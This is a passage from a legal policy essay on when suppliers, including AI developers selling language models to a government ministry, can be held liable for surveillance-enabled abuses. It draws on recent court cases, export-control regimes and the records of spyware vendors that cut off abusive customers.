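Human rights lawyers object most to the breadth of the ruling. Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues who supported the plaintiffs in court, says the justices could have sent the case back for lower courts to examine the evidence. Instead, they chose a rule that protects a company even if the evidence proves the plaintiffs' worst allegations. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026) notes that nearly all claims against companies under the statute alleged aiding and abetting, so the decision largely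 ends corporate liability under it.

Before the ruling, the Yale law professor Harold Koh warned that a win for Cisco could make the United States a "safe harbor for digital abusers". He also worried about companies that help the US government, for instance by building a mass surveillance system for it to use against its opponents. The Alien Tort Statute never gave Americans much protection against this, because only foreigners could sue under it.

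A company that sells the police ordinary routers can reasonably fear unpredictable lawsuits, but that fear is a weak reason to protect a company that designed features to find a persecuted group and trained the people persecuting it, as the plaintiffs alleged Cisco did. Limiting liability to suppliers that customised a product for abuse would have addressed most of the business concern. The majority thought that decision belonged to Congress, so it did not try to set such a limit.

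The ruling may also affect contractors not involved in surveillance. Former detainees sued the military contractor CACI under the same statute over torture at Iraq's Abu Ghraib prison, and in July 2026 CACI filed a brief about the decision in its appeal (CACI, 2026).

### Suppliers of general services

Three years earlier, the Supreme Court had considered what a company owes to people harmed by users of a service that is open to everyone. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They sued under a terrorism law that expressly covers aiding and abetting, so judges did not have to create the claim. They alleged that the companies knew the group was using their platforms to recruit and raise money but did too little to stop it.

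The justices unanimously rejected the claim. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* explains that the court required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". The court feared that a looser standard could make ordinary merchants liable for any misuse of their goods. The companies had to have helped with the attack itself, not just the Islamic State in general. Their algorithms recommended Islamic State videos to some users but sorted all content in the same way, so the court considered this passive assistance and was reluctant to punish a mere failure to act.

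The blog's author doubts that the ruling protects every kind of business. A social media platform runs automatically once built, while a bank may know a good deal about its customers. Justice Jackson warned in a separate opinion that cases with different facts could come out differently.

In March 2026 the court set a similar limit in copyright law, holding that an internet provider, Cox, was not liable just because it knew that some subscribers were pirating music. According to Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* (2026), the plaintiffs had to show that Cox encouraged the infringement or provided a service tailored to it. Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability* (2026) describes possible implications for generative AI services. Copyright decisions do not control cases about torture, but this one suggests that the justices distrust liability based on knowledge alone.

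### A general model and a customised one

Suppose the interior ministry can buy either an ordinary language model on standard terms or a version that the developer tunes for its security police. After *Cisco*, the ministry's victims have no claim against the developer under the Alien Tort Statute in either case. The two elements of aiding and abetting still matter because they appear in other laws and help show how much of the blame a developer shares for what its customer does.

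| | Ordinary model | Tuned for the security police |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The version everyone buys | Trained on calls that the police marked as subversive |
| Sales talks | Price, speed, supported languages | How well it finds protest organisers |
| After delivery | Automatic updates | Engineers retrain it on calls by people the police have arrested |
| Alternatives | Several similar models | Nothing else works in the province's dialect |
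| Closest case | *Taamneh*, where the claim failed | *Cisco*, where an appeals court thought the alleged facts sufficient |

The ordinary sale looks much like *Taamneh*. The model summarises the ministry's calls just as it would summarise a company's meetings, and the developer has done nothing to help with any particular arrest. But the developer can look into a declared ministry's record, as a bank can look into a large depositor, and can refuse the sale. A developer that kept supplying its model while knowing that the police were torturing people they found through it would be harder to defend than Twitter was. A court that applied the reasoning in the Cox case might still find the developer not liable, since the model has many lawful uses and the developer did not tailor it to abuse.

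Customising a product can be evidence of both elements, because it can make the ministry's searches more effective and it shows what the developer understood about them. An engineer who trains a model to recognise a protest movement's slang almost certainly realises that somebody wants to find protesters. Other changes are much weaker evidence of what the developer understood. Training on the province's dialect, for example, would improve transcripts of kidnappers' calls as well as journalists' calls, so a court would have to look at what the ministry asked for and how the developer replied.

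The two lower courts in the Cisco case disagreed about when a company that knows the police want to find protesters can also be taken to know that they will torture them. The trial judge treated the arrests as ordinary policing unless the plaintiffs could show that Cisco expected worse. The Ninth Circuit inferred Cisco's knowledge from the company's own documents and years of public reports. The Ninth Circuit's approach seems more realistic where abuse in custody is routine and well documented. A developer that tuned a model for a police force with that record could not plausibly claim to be surprised by torture. A developer whose police customer was first reported to use torture a year after delivery would have a good defence for that year and a much weaker one afterwards.

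Removing a safeguard can also show knowledge, depending on the safeguard. Homicide detectives need a model that will discuss violence, so removing a restriction on that topic for them would not by itself show that the developer knew of any abuse. But if the model has been refusing to rank callers by their loyalty to the president, and the developer removes that refusal because the ministry complains, the developer knows it is helping the ministry rank people by political loyalty.

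Support after delivery may be the easiest help to connect to a particular victim. If an engineer fixes a fault that stopped the system from flagging an organiser's calls, and the police arrest the organiser the next day, the developer can't say it only provided infrastructure. It is less clear whether hosting the model counts as aiding abuses. The developer's own servers produce each summary, which sounds more active than leaving a video online, but the process is automatic and the same for every customer.

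A knowledge standard could give developers another reason not to investigate their customers. Courts can reduce that incentive by assuming a company knew about abuses that were common knowledge, as the Ninth Circuit was prepared to do. But public reports usually describe what the police do to prisoners without identifying the software that helped find them, so a developer that sold an ordinary model could still deny knowing that the model had played any part.

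Most people in the province would have no claim of this kind under either contract. The Falun Gong plaintiffs' international law claims concerned abuses such as torture, arbitrary detention, forced labour and killings, not surveillance itself. If the ministry recorded, summarised and filed a family's calls but the police never visited them, the family would need a privacy law to have a claim.

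## Other routes to liability for suppliers

After *Cisco*, foreigners harmed with an American company's help need a law that already lets them sue. Some laws do, and data protection law may even cover the family whose calls the ministry only filed. The leading cases stood as follows in late 2026:

| Law | Leading case | State of mind to prove | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| US computer misuse law | WhatsApp against NSO Group, a spyware maker | Intentional access without permission | $4.4 million judgment and an injunction; NSO has appealed |
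| Another country's law, applied by a US court | Sudanese refugees against the bank BNP Paribas | Negligence, though the bank disputes this | Verdict of nearly $21 million; the bank has appealed |
| French criminal law | Amesys and Nexa, which sold surveillance systems; Lafarge, a cement maker | Knowledge | Charges against Amesys and Nexa executives in 2021; Lafarge still under investigation for complicity |
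| EU data protection law | Complaint against Microsoft in Ireland | None for an order to stop; intent or negligence for a fine | Under assessment in December 2025, the latest known stage |

### Computer misuse: WhatsApp v. NSO Group

The Israeli company NSO Group sells governments Pegasus, spyware that can take over a phone without its owner clicking on anything. In 2019, Pegasus reached about 1,400 WhatsApp users through WhatsApp's own infrastructure. WhatsApp and its parent company, now called Meta, sued NSO in California. They relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the main federal law against hacking), a similar state law and WhatsApp's terms of service, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026).

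The federal law covers anyone who intentionally gets into a computer without permission, so WhatsApp did not have to show that NSO knew what its customers would do to the people they spied on. In late 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton found NSO liable under both hacking laws and for breach of contract. She also penalised the company for refusing to hand over evidence, as the privacy group EPIC's *NSO Group Liable Under CFAA for Hacking WhatsApp Servers* records.

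A jury then awarded $167 million in punitive damages, but Hamilton ruled the amount excessive, according to *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million* (Kovacs, 2025). The final judgment was for $4,447,190, less than 3% of the jury's figure.

The injunction may hurt NSO more than the damages. In October 2025 Hamilton ordered the company to stop targeting WhatsApp. NSO had warned that such an order could "force NSO out of business", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group appeals order requiring it to stop targeting WhatsApp*. In December she refused to suspend the order during NSO's appeal, as Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025) reports. NSO is challenging the liability ruling, the injunction and the damages in the Ninth Circuit. The damages were awarded to WhatsApp and Meta, and the people whose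 phones Pegasus infected were not parties to the case.

This law would rarely cover the interior ministry's purchase. If a phone company gives the police the calls, nobody has to break into anything, and the model only reads files the ministry already holds. A developer would be more exposed if it supplied an AI agent that broke into residents' phones or messaging accounts. The claimant would have to prove that the developer, and not just the ministry, intentionally accessed those devices without permission. That would be easier if the agent ran on the developer's servers than if the ministry ran it on a closed network. The law also exempts lawfully authorised investigations by American police and intelligence agencies, so it offers little to people those agencies watch.

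### Foreign law in an American court: the BNP Paribas case

BNP Paribas, a French bank, pleaded guilty in 2014 to conspiring to evade American sanctions on Sudan, Iran and Cuba. Sudanese refugees then sued it in New York. They alleged that it had been the Sudanese government's main bank from 1997 to 2007, and that the oil money it handled had helped pay for the army's atrocities.

The refugees brought ordinary injury claims, such as aiding and abetting assault, instead of relying on international law. *BNP Paribas Case Could Upend Global Banking Norms* (Polkes, Matsuoka and Gordon, 2026) reports that their lawyer has acknowledged this was a way to avoid the high bar courts had set for claims under the Alien Tort Statute. A judge dismissed the case in 2018 under a doctrine that keeps American courts from ruling on a foreign government's official acts, but an appeals court revived it. The trial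 court then decided to apply Swiss law because most of the transactions had gone through the bank's Geneva branch.

Under Swiss law, an accomplice shares liability with the main wrongdoer. Judge Alison Nathan set out the test in a 2021 ruling, *Opinion & Order*. The test requires that the main wrongdoer committed an illicit act, that the accomplice consciously assisted and "knew or should have known" that it was contributing, and that its help caused the harm.

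The two sides' Swiss law experts disagreed about the meaning of "consciously". The bank's expert said the help had to be deliberate, and quoted a Swiss judgment in his own translation. The plaintiffs' expert replied that he had mistranslated the French *consciemment*, and claimed to have written the work the Swiss court was citing in that passage. Nathan agreed with the plaintiffs' expert that negligence was enough. She cited another Swiss case in which drunken soldiers held a shooting contest in a hotel garden and hit a guest in the eye. The Swiss court held the innkeeper liable even though he may not have known about the contest.

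In October 2025 a jury awarded three of the refugees nearly $21 million. The trial judge, Alvin Hellerstein, has delayed thousands of further claims until the appeal is over, according to Bloomberg Law's *BNP Paribas Says It's Appealing $21 Million Sudan Verdict* (2026). The Swiss and American governments support the bank on appeal. Human rights groups led by ECCHR (2026), a legal organisation in Berlin, filed a brief supporting the refugees in August.

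Switzerland says that the bank's transactions were lawful there and that Hellerstein wrongly kept the jury from hearing this. Its *Leave to File Brief as Amicus Curiae* (2026) describes the verdict as resting on a theory of liability "that no Swiss court would ever recognize". American courts normally give substantial weight to a government's reading of its own law, so the negligence standard may not survive. But a ruling on Swiss law alone would not stop plaintiffs from trying the same approach with another country's law.

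Polkes and his co-authors, who work for a firm that defends companies, warn that banks would have to check and document human rights risks even for lawful services. That would be a burden, but the UN Guiding Principles already ask companies to do much the same due diligence.

A prisoner from the province could bring a similar claim against the developer. If the developer ran the project from an office in Zurich, a court might apply Swiss law. The prisoner would then have to prove that the police tortured him, that the developer knowingly supplied the model, that with reasonable care it would have realised the model would help the police do such things, and that this help caused his injuries. Newspaper reports about the police might be enough to prove the third point. If the developer did the work in California, the court would probably apply Californian law, which generally requires proof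 that the supplier actually knew about the wrong it was helping.

### Criminal complicity in France

French prosecutors and investigating magistrates can pursue companies as accomplices to crimes abroad, and campaign groups can start the process with a complaint. The case closest to the interior ministry's purchase is that of Amesys, a French company that sold surveillance equipment to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya. Two human rights organisations, FIDH and LDH, filed a complaint in October 2011. They alleged that his government used the equipment to intercept private internet communications, and to find and torture his opponents, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amesys lawsuit re Libya*. Amesys confirmed that it had an agreement with Libya and said the equipment could not monitor telephone lines, but this does not address the allegation about internet communications.

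In 2017 the same groups filed a complaint about sales to Egypt by the company's successor, Nexa Technologies (FIDH, *Surveillance and torture in Egypt and Libya*). In June 2021 magistrates charged a former head of Amesys and three current and former Nexa executives with complicity in torture (Elzas, 2021, *French executives of Amesys and Nexa Technologies face torture charges*). They charged Nexa itself that October. In France such charges mean magistrates have found serious evidence, but they do not guarantee a trial. It is unclear whether the charges still stand, and the case has apparently not reached trial fifteen years after the first complaint.

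The cement maker Lafarge paid Islamic State and other armed groups in Syria to keep its plant there running. In September 2021, France's highest criminal court ruled in the case that an accomplice to crimes against humanity must know that others are committing them, or are about to, and that its help makes them easier to commit. A company that knows this can be liable even if it only wanted to stay in business.

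*Lafarge trial*, a Justice Info article, says the ruling could lead to prosecutions of companies that sell arms to governments committing such crimes. It reports at least thirteen French criminal proceedings against companies or their executives for complicity in international crimes. But the case concerned payments to a group whose only purpose was criminal. An interior ministry also has lawful functions, such as issuing passports and investigating burglaries, so a developer could do business with one without knowing that it was helping to commit a crime.

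In April 2026 a Paris court convicted Lafarge of lesser offences, financing terrorism and violating sanctions. It sentenced the former chief executive, Bruno Lafont, to six years in prison, and his lawyer said he would appeal. The company had paid nearly €5.6 million to armed groups and intermediaries and was fined €1.125 million, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Le cimentier Lafarge reconnu coupable de financement du terrorisme en Syrie*. A fine of about a fifth of the payments will do little to deter a large company, though the risk of prison may deter its executives. The court refused compensation to Lafarge's former Syrian employees, holding that individuals cannot be victims of terrorism financing, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *An unprecedented verdict* explains. The investigation into complicity in crimes against humanity was still open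 after the verdict.

To bring a case like this over the ministry's purchase, residents of the province would need a connection to France, such as a French developer or a French victim. They would also have to show that the police committed torture or a crime against humanity, that people at the developer knew about it, and that the model made it easier. Showing that those people were ignorant through carelessness would not be enough in a French case, though it might be under Nathan's reading of Swiss law.

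A Swedish court may soon issue another important ruling. Swedish prosecutors accuse two former oil executives, Ian Lundin and Alex Schneiter, of complicity in war crimes in Sudan. According to *Swedish court to rule in December on oil execs*, prosecutors say the executives asked Sudan's government to put its army in charge of security at an exploration site, and that bombings and killings of civilians followed. The court has postponed its judgment from 3 December 2026 to 17 February 2027, according to Stockholms tingsrätt's *Judgment in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan* (2026).

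### Data protection: the Irish complaint against Microsoft

Under European data protection law, people can complain about surveillance itself, even if nobody arrests or hurts them. The law applies to processing by a company's EU establishments wherever the people concerned live. In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) and the campaign group Eko complained about Microsoft to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, because Microsoft has its European headquarters in Ireland. An Israeli military unit had used Microsoft's cloud to store intercepted Palestinian calls. The ICCL represents Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, as well as people in the EU who often communicate with them, according to Irish Legal News' *Irish data watchdog urged to investigate Microsoft's work for IDF*.

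The groups accuse Microsoft of unlawfully processing these people's data, which enabled the Israeli military to watch and target them. They also allege that Microsoft helped remove the data from EU servers in a way that frustrated any investigation, the Irish Examiner reported. Another allegation is that Azure hosts important parts of Al Minasseq, a system the ICCL calls central to Israel's control of Palestinians' movement, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ICCL files Gaza complaint against Microsoft*. Microsoft disputes the ICCL's claims about how effective the company's own inquiries were, according to The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland* (2025). The regulator said that month that the complaint was "currently under assessment", according to Al-Monitor's *Microsoft faces complaint EU over Israeli surveillance data* (2025). It is unclear whether it has since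 opened a formal inquiry.

A regulator can order a company to stop unlawful processing without proving what the company knew, but to fine it, the regulator must show intent or negligence. The family in the province would have to show that a company with an EU establishment handled their calls at or through that establishment, and that it broke its own duties under the law. They could show this more easily against the cloud company than against the developer. If the cloud company runs the model and passes nothing back, the developer may not be processing the family's data at all, so keeping the calls from the developer's staff could also shield the developer from complaints.

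### Secrecy

NSO's refusal to hand over evidence is a familiar problem in such cases, but claimants can also weaken their case by protecting their own secrets. In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Judge Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt for breaking the injunction. A Meta investigator said he had found 23 new accounts with technical signs of NSO testing. WhatsApp would not explain in detail how he had found them, because spyware companies could use the explanation to avoid detection. *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) reports that on 16 October Hamilton ruled that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting its evidence and had not proved its case. Apple had dropped its lawsuit against NSO in 2024 because it feared exposing security information.

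Natalia Krapiva of the digital rights group Access Now told Smalley that demanding such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity for the spyware industry". Her worry is reasonable, but a judge also needs more than the opposing side's word before punishing a company. Courts can sometimes examine sensitive evidence in private, but this would help only if the defendant's lawyers could see enough of it to respond.

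An AI developer would face the same dilemma if it sued a government customer's contractor for evading a ban. Residents of the province would have even less evidence, because the ministry would probably classify both the contract and the logs. The Irish complainants had internal files from whistleblowers, and the Sudanese refugees could build on a criminal investigation that had ended in a guilty plea. Without such help, a prisoner from the province would struggle even to begin a case.

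### Jurisdiction

In the BNP Paribas case, an American jury applied Swiss law to a French bank over harm in Sudan. The court had dropped the bank's American subsidiaries from the case before the verdict. Switzerland believes the result intrudes on its right to regulate banks on its territory. Other governments could object for the same reason if a foreign court judged sales that their laws allowed.

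Jurisdiction over the company would be less of a problem with most leading AI developers, because they are based in the United States and people can sue them there. But a US court could not easily force the interior ministry to produce documents or witnesses. Courts in the ministry's country might refuse to help, particularly if the emergency law had barred them from hearing the province's complaints.

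### Causation and distance from the act

In *Sudan Litigation* (2025), BNP Paribas argues that it handled routine trade in goods such as oil, cotton and grain, never weapons, and that this did not cause the refugees' injuries. Its lawyers also pointed out that Sudan had abused people before and after the period in question. But under the Swiss test that the plaintiffs' expert described, claimants have to show that the harm would not otherwise have happened at the same time, in the same way or on the same scale, not that they would have been safe.

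The developer could likewise say that the police were arresting protesters long before they had a language model. But its position would be worse than the bank's in one respect, because a log might show that the model identified a caller the day before the police arrested him, whereas nobody can trace a particular payment for oil to a particular beating. The claimant would still have to get hold of the log, and even a strong case on causation could fail if the log were kept secret.

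Distance from the surveillance would help the developer more. NSO was liable for its own role in getting into WhatsApp's systems, and Amesys allegedly sold surveillance equipment to the government that used it. A developer whose model reaches the ministry through a cloud company and an integrator can argue that others designed the surveillance system and chose its targets. That argument would be weak if the developer had tuned the model for the security police, but otherwise it would often work. When it did, claimants would do better to pursue the integrator that built the search tool or the cloud company that stored the calls.

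## The view that suppliers should monitor end use

Supporters of end-use monitoring want suppliers to look for abuse while they can still stop it, because lawsuits and prosecutions come after the harm and the people harmed rarely have the contract or the logs. They would treat powerful AI models much as governments treat arms. The seller would find out who the buyer is, put in writing what the buyer may do with the model, check after delivery that the buyer is complying, and cut off a buyer that isn't.

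Supporters of monitoring mainly argue that a contract limit protects nobody if no one notices a breach. The interior ministry could promise not to analyse the calls of people under no suspicion, then analyse those calls in secret. The supplier at least has a continuing relationship with the ministry, and often something the ministry still wants, such as updates or technical support.

Supporters can also point out that governments already control exports of the equipment that records calls. The EU added telecommunications interception systems to its export controls in 2012 after Libya's government had used such tools, according to the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024). If a supplier needs a licence to export interception equipment to a ministry, it seems odd that nobody has to ask about the model that analyses the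 intercepted calls.

The argument assumes that arms monitoring catches abuse. The American programmes, which auditors have examined repeatedly, mostly look for something else.

### How the United States checks on its weapons

The State Department's Blue Lantern programme covers weapons and military equipment that companies export under licence. Officials check some deals before granting a licence, some before shipment and some after delivery. They choose cases partly by checking the parties against a watch list of about 295,000 names. In the 2025 fiscal year they opened more than 390 checks in 82 countries, up from 292 the year before, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. They closed more than 350 cases and judged 27% of them unfavourable. In 2024 the unfavourable share was more than a third, according to the same firm's *Defense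 Export Checks Find Continued Problems*.

These rates don't show how often ordinary exports go wrong, because officials use the watch list to pick out suspicious exports to check. The reasons for the unfavourable findings are more informative. In 55 cases somebody refused to cooperate. Officials cited damaging information or an unreliable foreign party in 29 cases, could not confirm the order or its arrival in 20, and could not confirm that the foreign party existed in nine. Five cases involved insecure storage. The damaging information may sometimes have concerned human rights, but most of these checks tested whether the buyer was genuine and had received the goods, and the interior ministry would easily pass such a check.

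The Pentagon's Golden Sentry programme covers weapons that the US government itself transfers to other governments. Recipients must agree to use the weapons only for their intended purpose, keep them secure, get permission before passing them on and let American officials observe how they use them, according to *Golden Sentry End-Use Monitoring Program* by DSCA, the Pentagon agency that manages the programme. Embassy staff make at least one routine check every quarter, usually while visiting a base for another reason. For sensitive items, such as certain missiles and night-vision devices, they inspect the storage site and count the items by serial number every year.

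DSCA describes Golden Sentry as a way to verify that recipients keep to the terms of their agreements, including the permitted purpose. But Pentagon officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the programme was "not designed to verify how recipients use equipment" (GAO, *Northern Triangle*, 2022). They said it was meant to confirm that recipients still had the equipment and were protecting it. To learn of misuse, they relied mainly on reports from third parties.

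This approach can miss misuse, as events in Guatemala showed. Between 2018 and 2021, Guatemalan officials allegedly misused Jeeps from the Pentagon several times, and the Pentagon concluded that they had once sent the Jeeps to intimidate US embassy staff. Counting the Jeeps would not have revealed this. Neither the Pentagon nor the State Department recorded most of the allegations. GAO recommended that the Pentagon evaluate whether Golden Sentry gives reasonable assurance about use, as the law requires where practicable. Three years later, officials were still working on a study of that question.

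The same priority appears in *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel* (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2025), which reviewed weapons sent to Israel. By November 2024 the Pentagon had records for only 44% of the items that needed enhanced monitoring, down from 69% before the war in Gaza, according to *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (Noury, 2025). The inspector general blamed staff shortages and wartime conditions and warned that adversaries might get hold of American technology, but the count was not prompted by concern that Israel might use the weapons unlawfully.

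Officials do sometimes learn of misuse in other ways. As of February 2025, DSCA was tracking 158 possible violations of transfer agreements, according to GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025). Officials had learned of 12 from the press or social media, 15 from the foreign governments and only four from DSCA's compliance visits. Embassy staff reported many of the rest. One staff member noticed markings on some vehicles which suggested that the recipient had given the vehicles to an unauthorised unit.

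Discovering possible violations often had little effect. The State Department, which investigates these incidents, had reported three violations to Congress since 2019 and could not show that it had decided whether most of the other incidents needed reporting. In 2025, an official responsible for a 2020 report that a terrorist organisation had obtained an American military vehicle could not remember the case. GAO examined 12 incidents and found that the United States had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the countries involved while the incidents were under investigation.

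In one of those 12 cases, DSCA reported that a country might be using an aircraft for unauthorised purposes. The State Department decided that there had been no violation, because the sale agreement had never clearly defined what the aircraft was for. A developer that checks the ministry's use against a ban on "mass surveillance" could reach the same conclusion if its usage policy doesn't clearly define the term.

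These programmes are useful because counting missiles helps keep them away from smugglers. In 2023 the State Department also set up a separate process for reports that foreign forces had harmed civilians with American weapons. But the arms trade's routine inspections weren't designed to monitor abuse, so people who want AI developers to do that can't simply copy them.

### The State Department's 2020 guidance

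In September 2020 the State Department published guidance that comes much closer to what supporters of monitoring want. It covers American products and services with "intended or unintended surveillance capabilities" that go to foreign governments or to private buyers close to them. The US State Department (2020) called the guidance voluntary.

The State Department's guidance appears to cover general language models. Ropes & Gray's *US State Department Issues Human Rights Compliance Guidance for Exporters* (2020) explains that the guidance covers anything a customer can use to monitor, collect or exploit people's communications, whether or not the seller authorises that use. Data analytics is one of the department's examples. Under the guidance, sellers should also consider whether a customer could use the product without modification to draw sensitive conclusions about identifiable people.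 The ministry's summaries would clearly do this. The guidance applies to hosted services as well as to products a customer installs, but not to sales to American agencies such as the Pentagon or ICE.

The recommended checks apply the due diligence in the UN Guiding Principles to surveillance. The department adds a list of warning signs, including vague interception powers, a lack of independent courts, an ongoing conflict and past misuse of similar products. Several would apply to the interior ministry, given its emergency law and restive province. The company should weigh each sign alongside the others and the circumstances, since no sign automatically ends the deal.

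The contract should limit how the customer may use the product and who may analyse the data. It should let the seller end access if, in its sole judgment, the customer is misusing the technology. Where practical, the department prefers cloud access rather than installation on the customer's premises, and licence keys that need regular renewal rather than permanent ones, so that sellers keep control. Resellers should do their own human rights checks.

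If the company receives a credible and significant complaint after the sale, the department suggests disabling the product remotely or limiting upgrades and support until an investigation is complete. It also suggests that the company report publicly every year on its checks and on credible complaints.

This is good advice for a seller of hosted models, and it is more specific than most of what developers have published about their own government sales. Its weakness is that the seller judges complaints and would lose revenue by upholding them.

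### Article 5 of the EU regulation

The European Union has a narrow but binding rule. Regulation 2021/821 controls exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. It mostly covers listed products, but Article 5 extends it to unlisted surveillance products that may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war.

Under Article 5, an exporter needs a licence if the national licensing authority tells it that its product is or may be intended for such a use. An exporter that has not been told this but is itself "aware" of the intended use must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence.

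In its guidelines, the Council of the European Union interprets "aware" as positive knowledge of the intended misuse, so a theoretical risk is not enough. It adds that exporters must take steps to learn enough to assess the risk. If a developer reads that the ministry's police arrest protesters but finds no sign that they plan to use its model for this, it would probably have no duty to notify. If the ministry's tender is for a tool to find protest organisers, the developer has positive knowledge. The authority can act on a weaker suspicion, so campaigners who hear of a sale might do better to warn the authority than the developer.

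Article 5 applies only to products "specially designed" for covert surveillance of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunications systems. According to the Council, covert surveillance must have been the main purpose of the design, though the product may have other uses. An ordinary language model is therefore not covered, whether the ministry downloads it or rents it. A version tuned to pick organisers out of intercepted calls might be covered, and an integrator's finished product for searching such calls very likely would be. The Council accepts that a system combining surveillance equipment with AI may qualify even if the equipment alone does not.

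The rule has two further gaps for AI. It binds exporters from the EU, so it does not cover an American developer selling from the United States. And if a European company let the ministry query a specially designed model on servers in Europe, the ministry would never receive the software, so it is unclear whether every national authority would treat that access as an export.

SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, found in October 2024 that use of Article 5 had been limited, probably in part because exporters were unsure how to apply it. Businesses had asked for practical examples, but the guidelines contain no case studies. EU governments rarely refuse licences for surveillance products in general. In 2024, they received 320 applications, granted 293 and turned down 13, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council*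 (2026). Most of the applications concerned telecommunications interception systems.

A low refusal rate could mean that exporters don't apply when they expect a refusal. Outsiders can't easily tell, because the Commission reports the types of technology separately from the destination countries. Inside Telecom's *EU Failing to Curb Surveillance Exports to Rights-Abusing Regimes, Report Warns* describes a Human Rights Watch report that criticised this separation. In June 2026 the European Commission (2026) began an evaluation of the whole regulation, which could lead to changes.

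### American export rules for models

The United States' AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 includes an export control on model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training and that are needed to run it. The control applies to closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations (Faegre Drinker, 2025). It excludes models whose weights are publicly available, and closed models less powerful than the best publicly available one, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

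In May 2025 the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS, announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, which sets licensing requirements, and would not enforce it. The bureau did not specifically address the controls on weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*. GAO later concluded that a blanket decision not to enforce an export rule can itself be a rule that agencies must submit to Congress. The AI Diffusion Rule "remains codified and legally in effect", according to the law firm Pillsbury, which advises exporters to keep checking their transactions against it.

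Even full enforcement would do little to protect the people on the calls, because the rule controls where weights go, and a ministry that sends transcripts to a model in an American data centre never receives any weights. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* does address cloud companies, but it warns them about helping certain foreign-owned customers train powerful models whose weights might then leave the country. The rule was meant to keep advanced AI from rivals and thieves, much as Golden Sentry guards missiles. Sanctions, and separate limits on helping some countries' military intelligence services, can still block particular sales, but for most government customers American export law lets the company decide whether to provide a hosted model.

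### How surveillance vendors responded to misuse

Sellers of spyware and phone-hacking tools have more experience than AI developers with customers who abuse their products. They sell almost entirely to governments, and several have promised to investigate and cut off abusers.

NSO Group, the maker of the Pegasus spyware, reported in 2021 that it had disconnected five customers since 2016 after investigating misuse, giving up more than $100 million in revenue. It did not name them, so outsiders could not judge whether it had acted quickly or caught the worst abuses. NSO says it cannot see whom its customers target, so an investigation normally starts when someone else suspects misuse and complains. NSO then asks the customer for the system's logs.

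A British court case gives a rare view of one investigation. In 2020, agents of Dubai's ruler used NSO's Pegasus spyware to hack the phones of his former wife, Princess Haya, and her lawyers during a dispute over their children. A researcher at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that studies spyware, found signs of the hacking and had her lawyers warned in August. NSO contacted one of the lawyers through an adviser the same day. The court later heard that NSO had ended the contract.

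The New York Times reported in 2021 that NSO had cancelled its Saudi contracts in 2018, after the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, but resumed the business the next year with the Israeli government's encouragement. A supplier's home government may therefore want it to keep a customer for diplomatic reasons.

Cellebrite, another Israeli company, sells police a tool for unlocking phones. In December 2024, Amnesty International published evidence that Serbian authorities had used it on the phones of journalists and activists, in some cases before installing spyware. Nine days later, Serbian police used the tool on a student protester's phone. Ten weeks after Amnesty's report, Cellebrite announced that it had stopped the customers concerned from using its products. It might have prevented the use of its tool on the student's phone if it had suspended the customers first and investigated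 afterwards, as the State Department recommends for credible complaints.

Paragon, which sells the spyware Graphite, acted faster. In January 2025 WhatsApp told about 90 users, including an Italian newspaper editor and people who rescue migrants at sea, that someone had targeted them with Graphite. Within about a week, news organisations reported that Paragon had ended its contracts with Italy. Paragon later said that it had offered the Italian authorities a way to check whether they had targeted the editor, and had ended the contracts because the authorities declined. The authorities disputed this. A parliamentary committee found that the intelligence services had lawfully authorised surveillance of some of the activists, and found no evidence that they had targeted the editor. The case shows that a supplier has to decide in advance what it is monitoring for, because surveillance of activists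 can be lawful and still breach a contract that protects them.

Sandvine, a Canadian company, makes equipment that inspects and filters internet traffic. Belarus used it to block websites around the disputed presidential election of August 2020. Sandvine ended the deal about five weeks after the vote, following reports by Bloomberg and protests from politicians and campaigners. In 2018, Citizen Lab linked Sandvine's equipment to interference with internet traffic in Egypt, which the company disputed. In 2023, Citizen Lab linked the equipment to an attempt to put spyware on an Egyptian opposition politician's phone. The US government put Sandvine on a trade blacklist in February 2024. That September, the company announced that it was leaving Egypt and dozens of other countries it considered undemocratic.

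| Case | Who discovered the misuse | How long the company took |
|---|---|---|
| NSO, Dubai | A Citizen Lab researcher; NSO gave its own warning the same day | Unclear when it ended the contract |
| Cellebrite, Serbia | Amnesty International | Ten weeks from publication |
| Paragon, Italy | WhatsApp | About a week from the warnings to users |
| Sandvine, Belarus | Journalists and internet users | About five weeks from the election |
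| Sandvine, Egypt | Citizen Lab | A year from the spyware finding, more than six from the first report |

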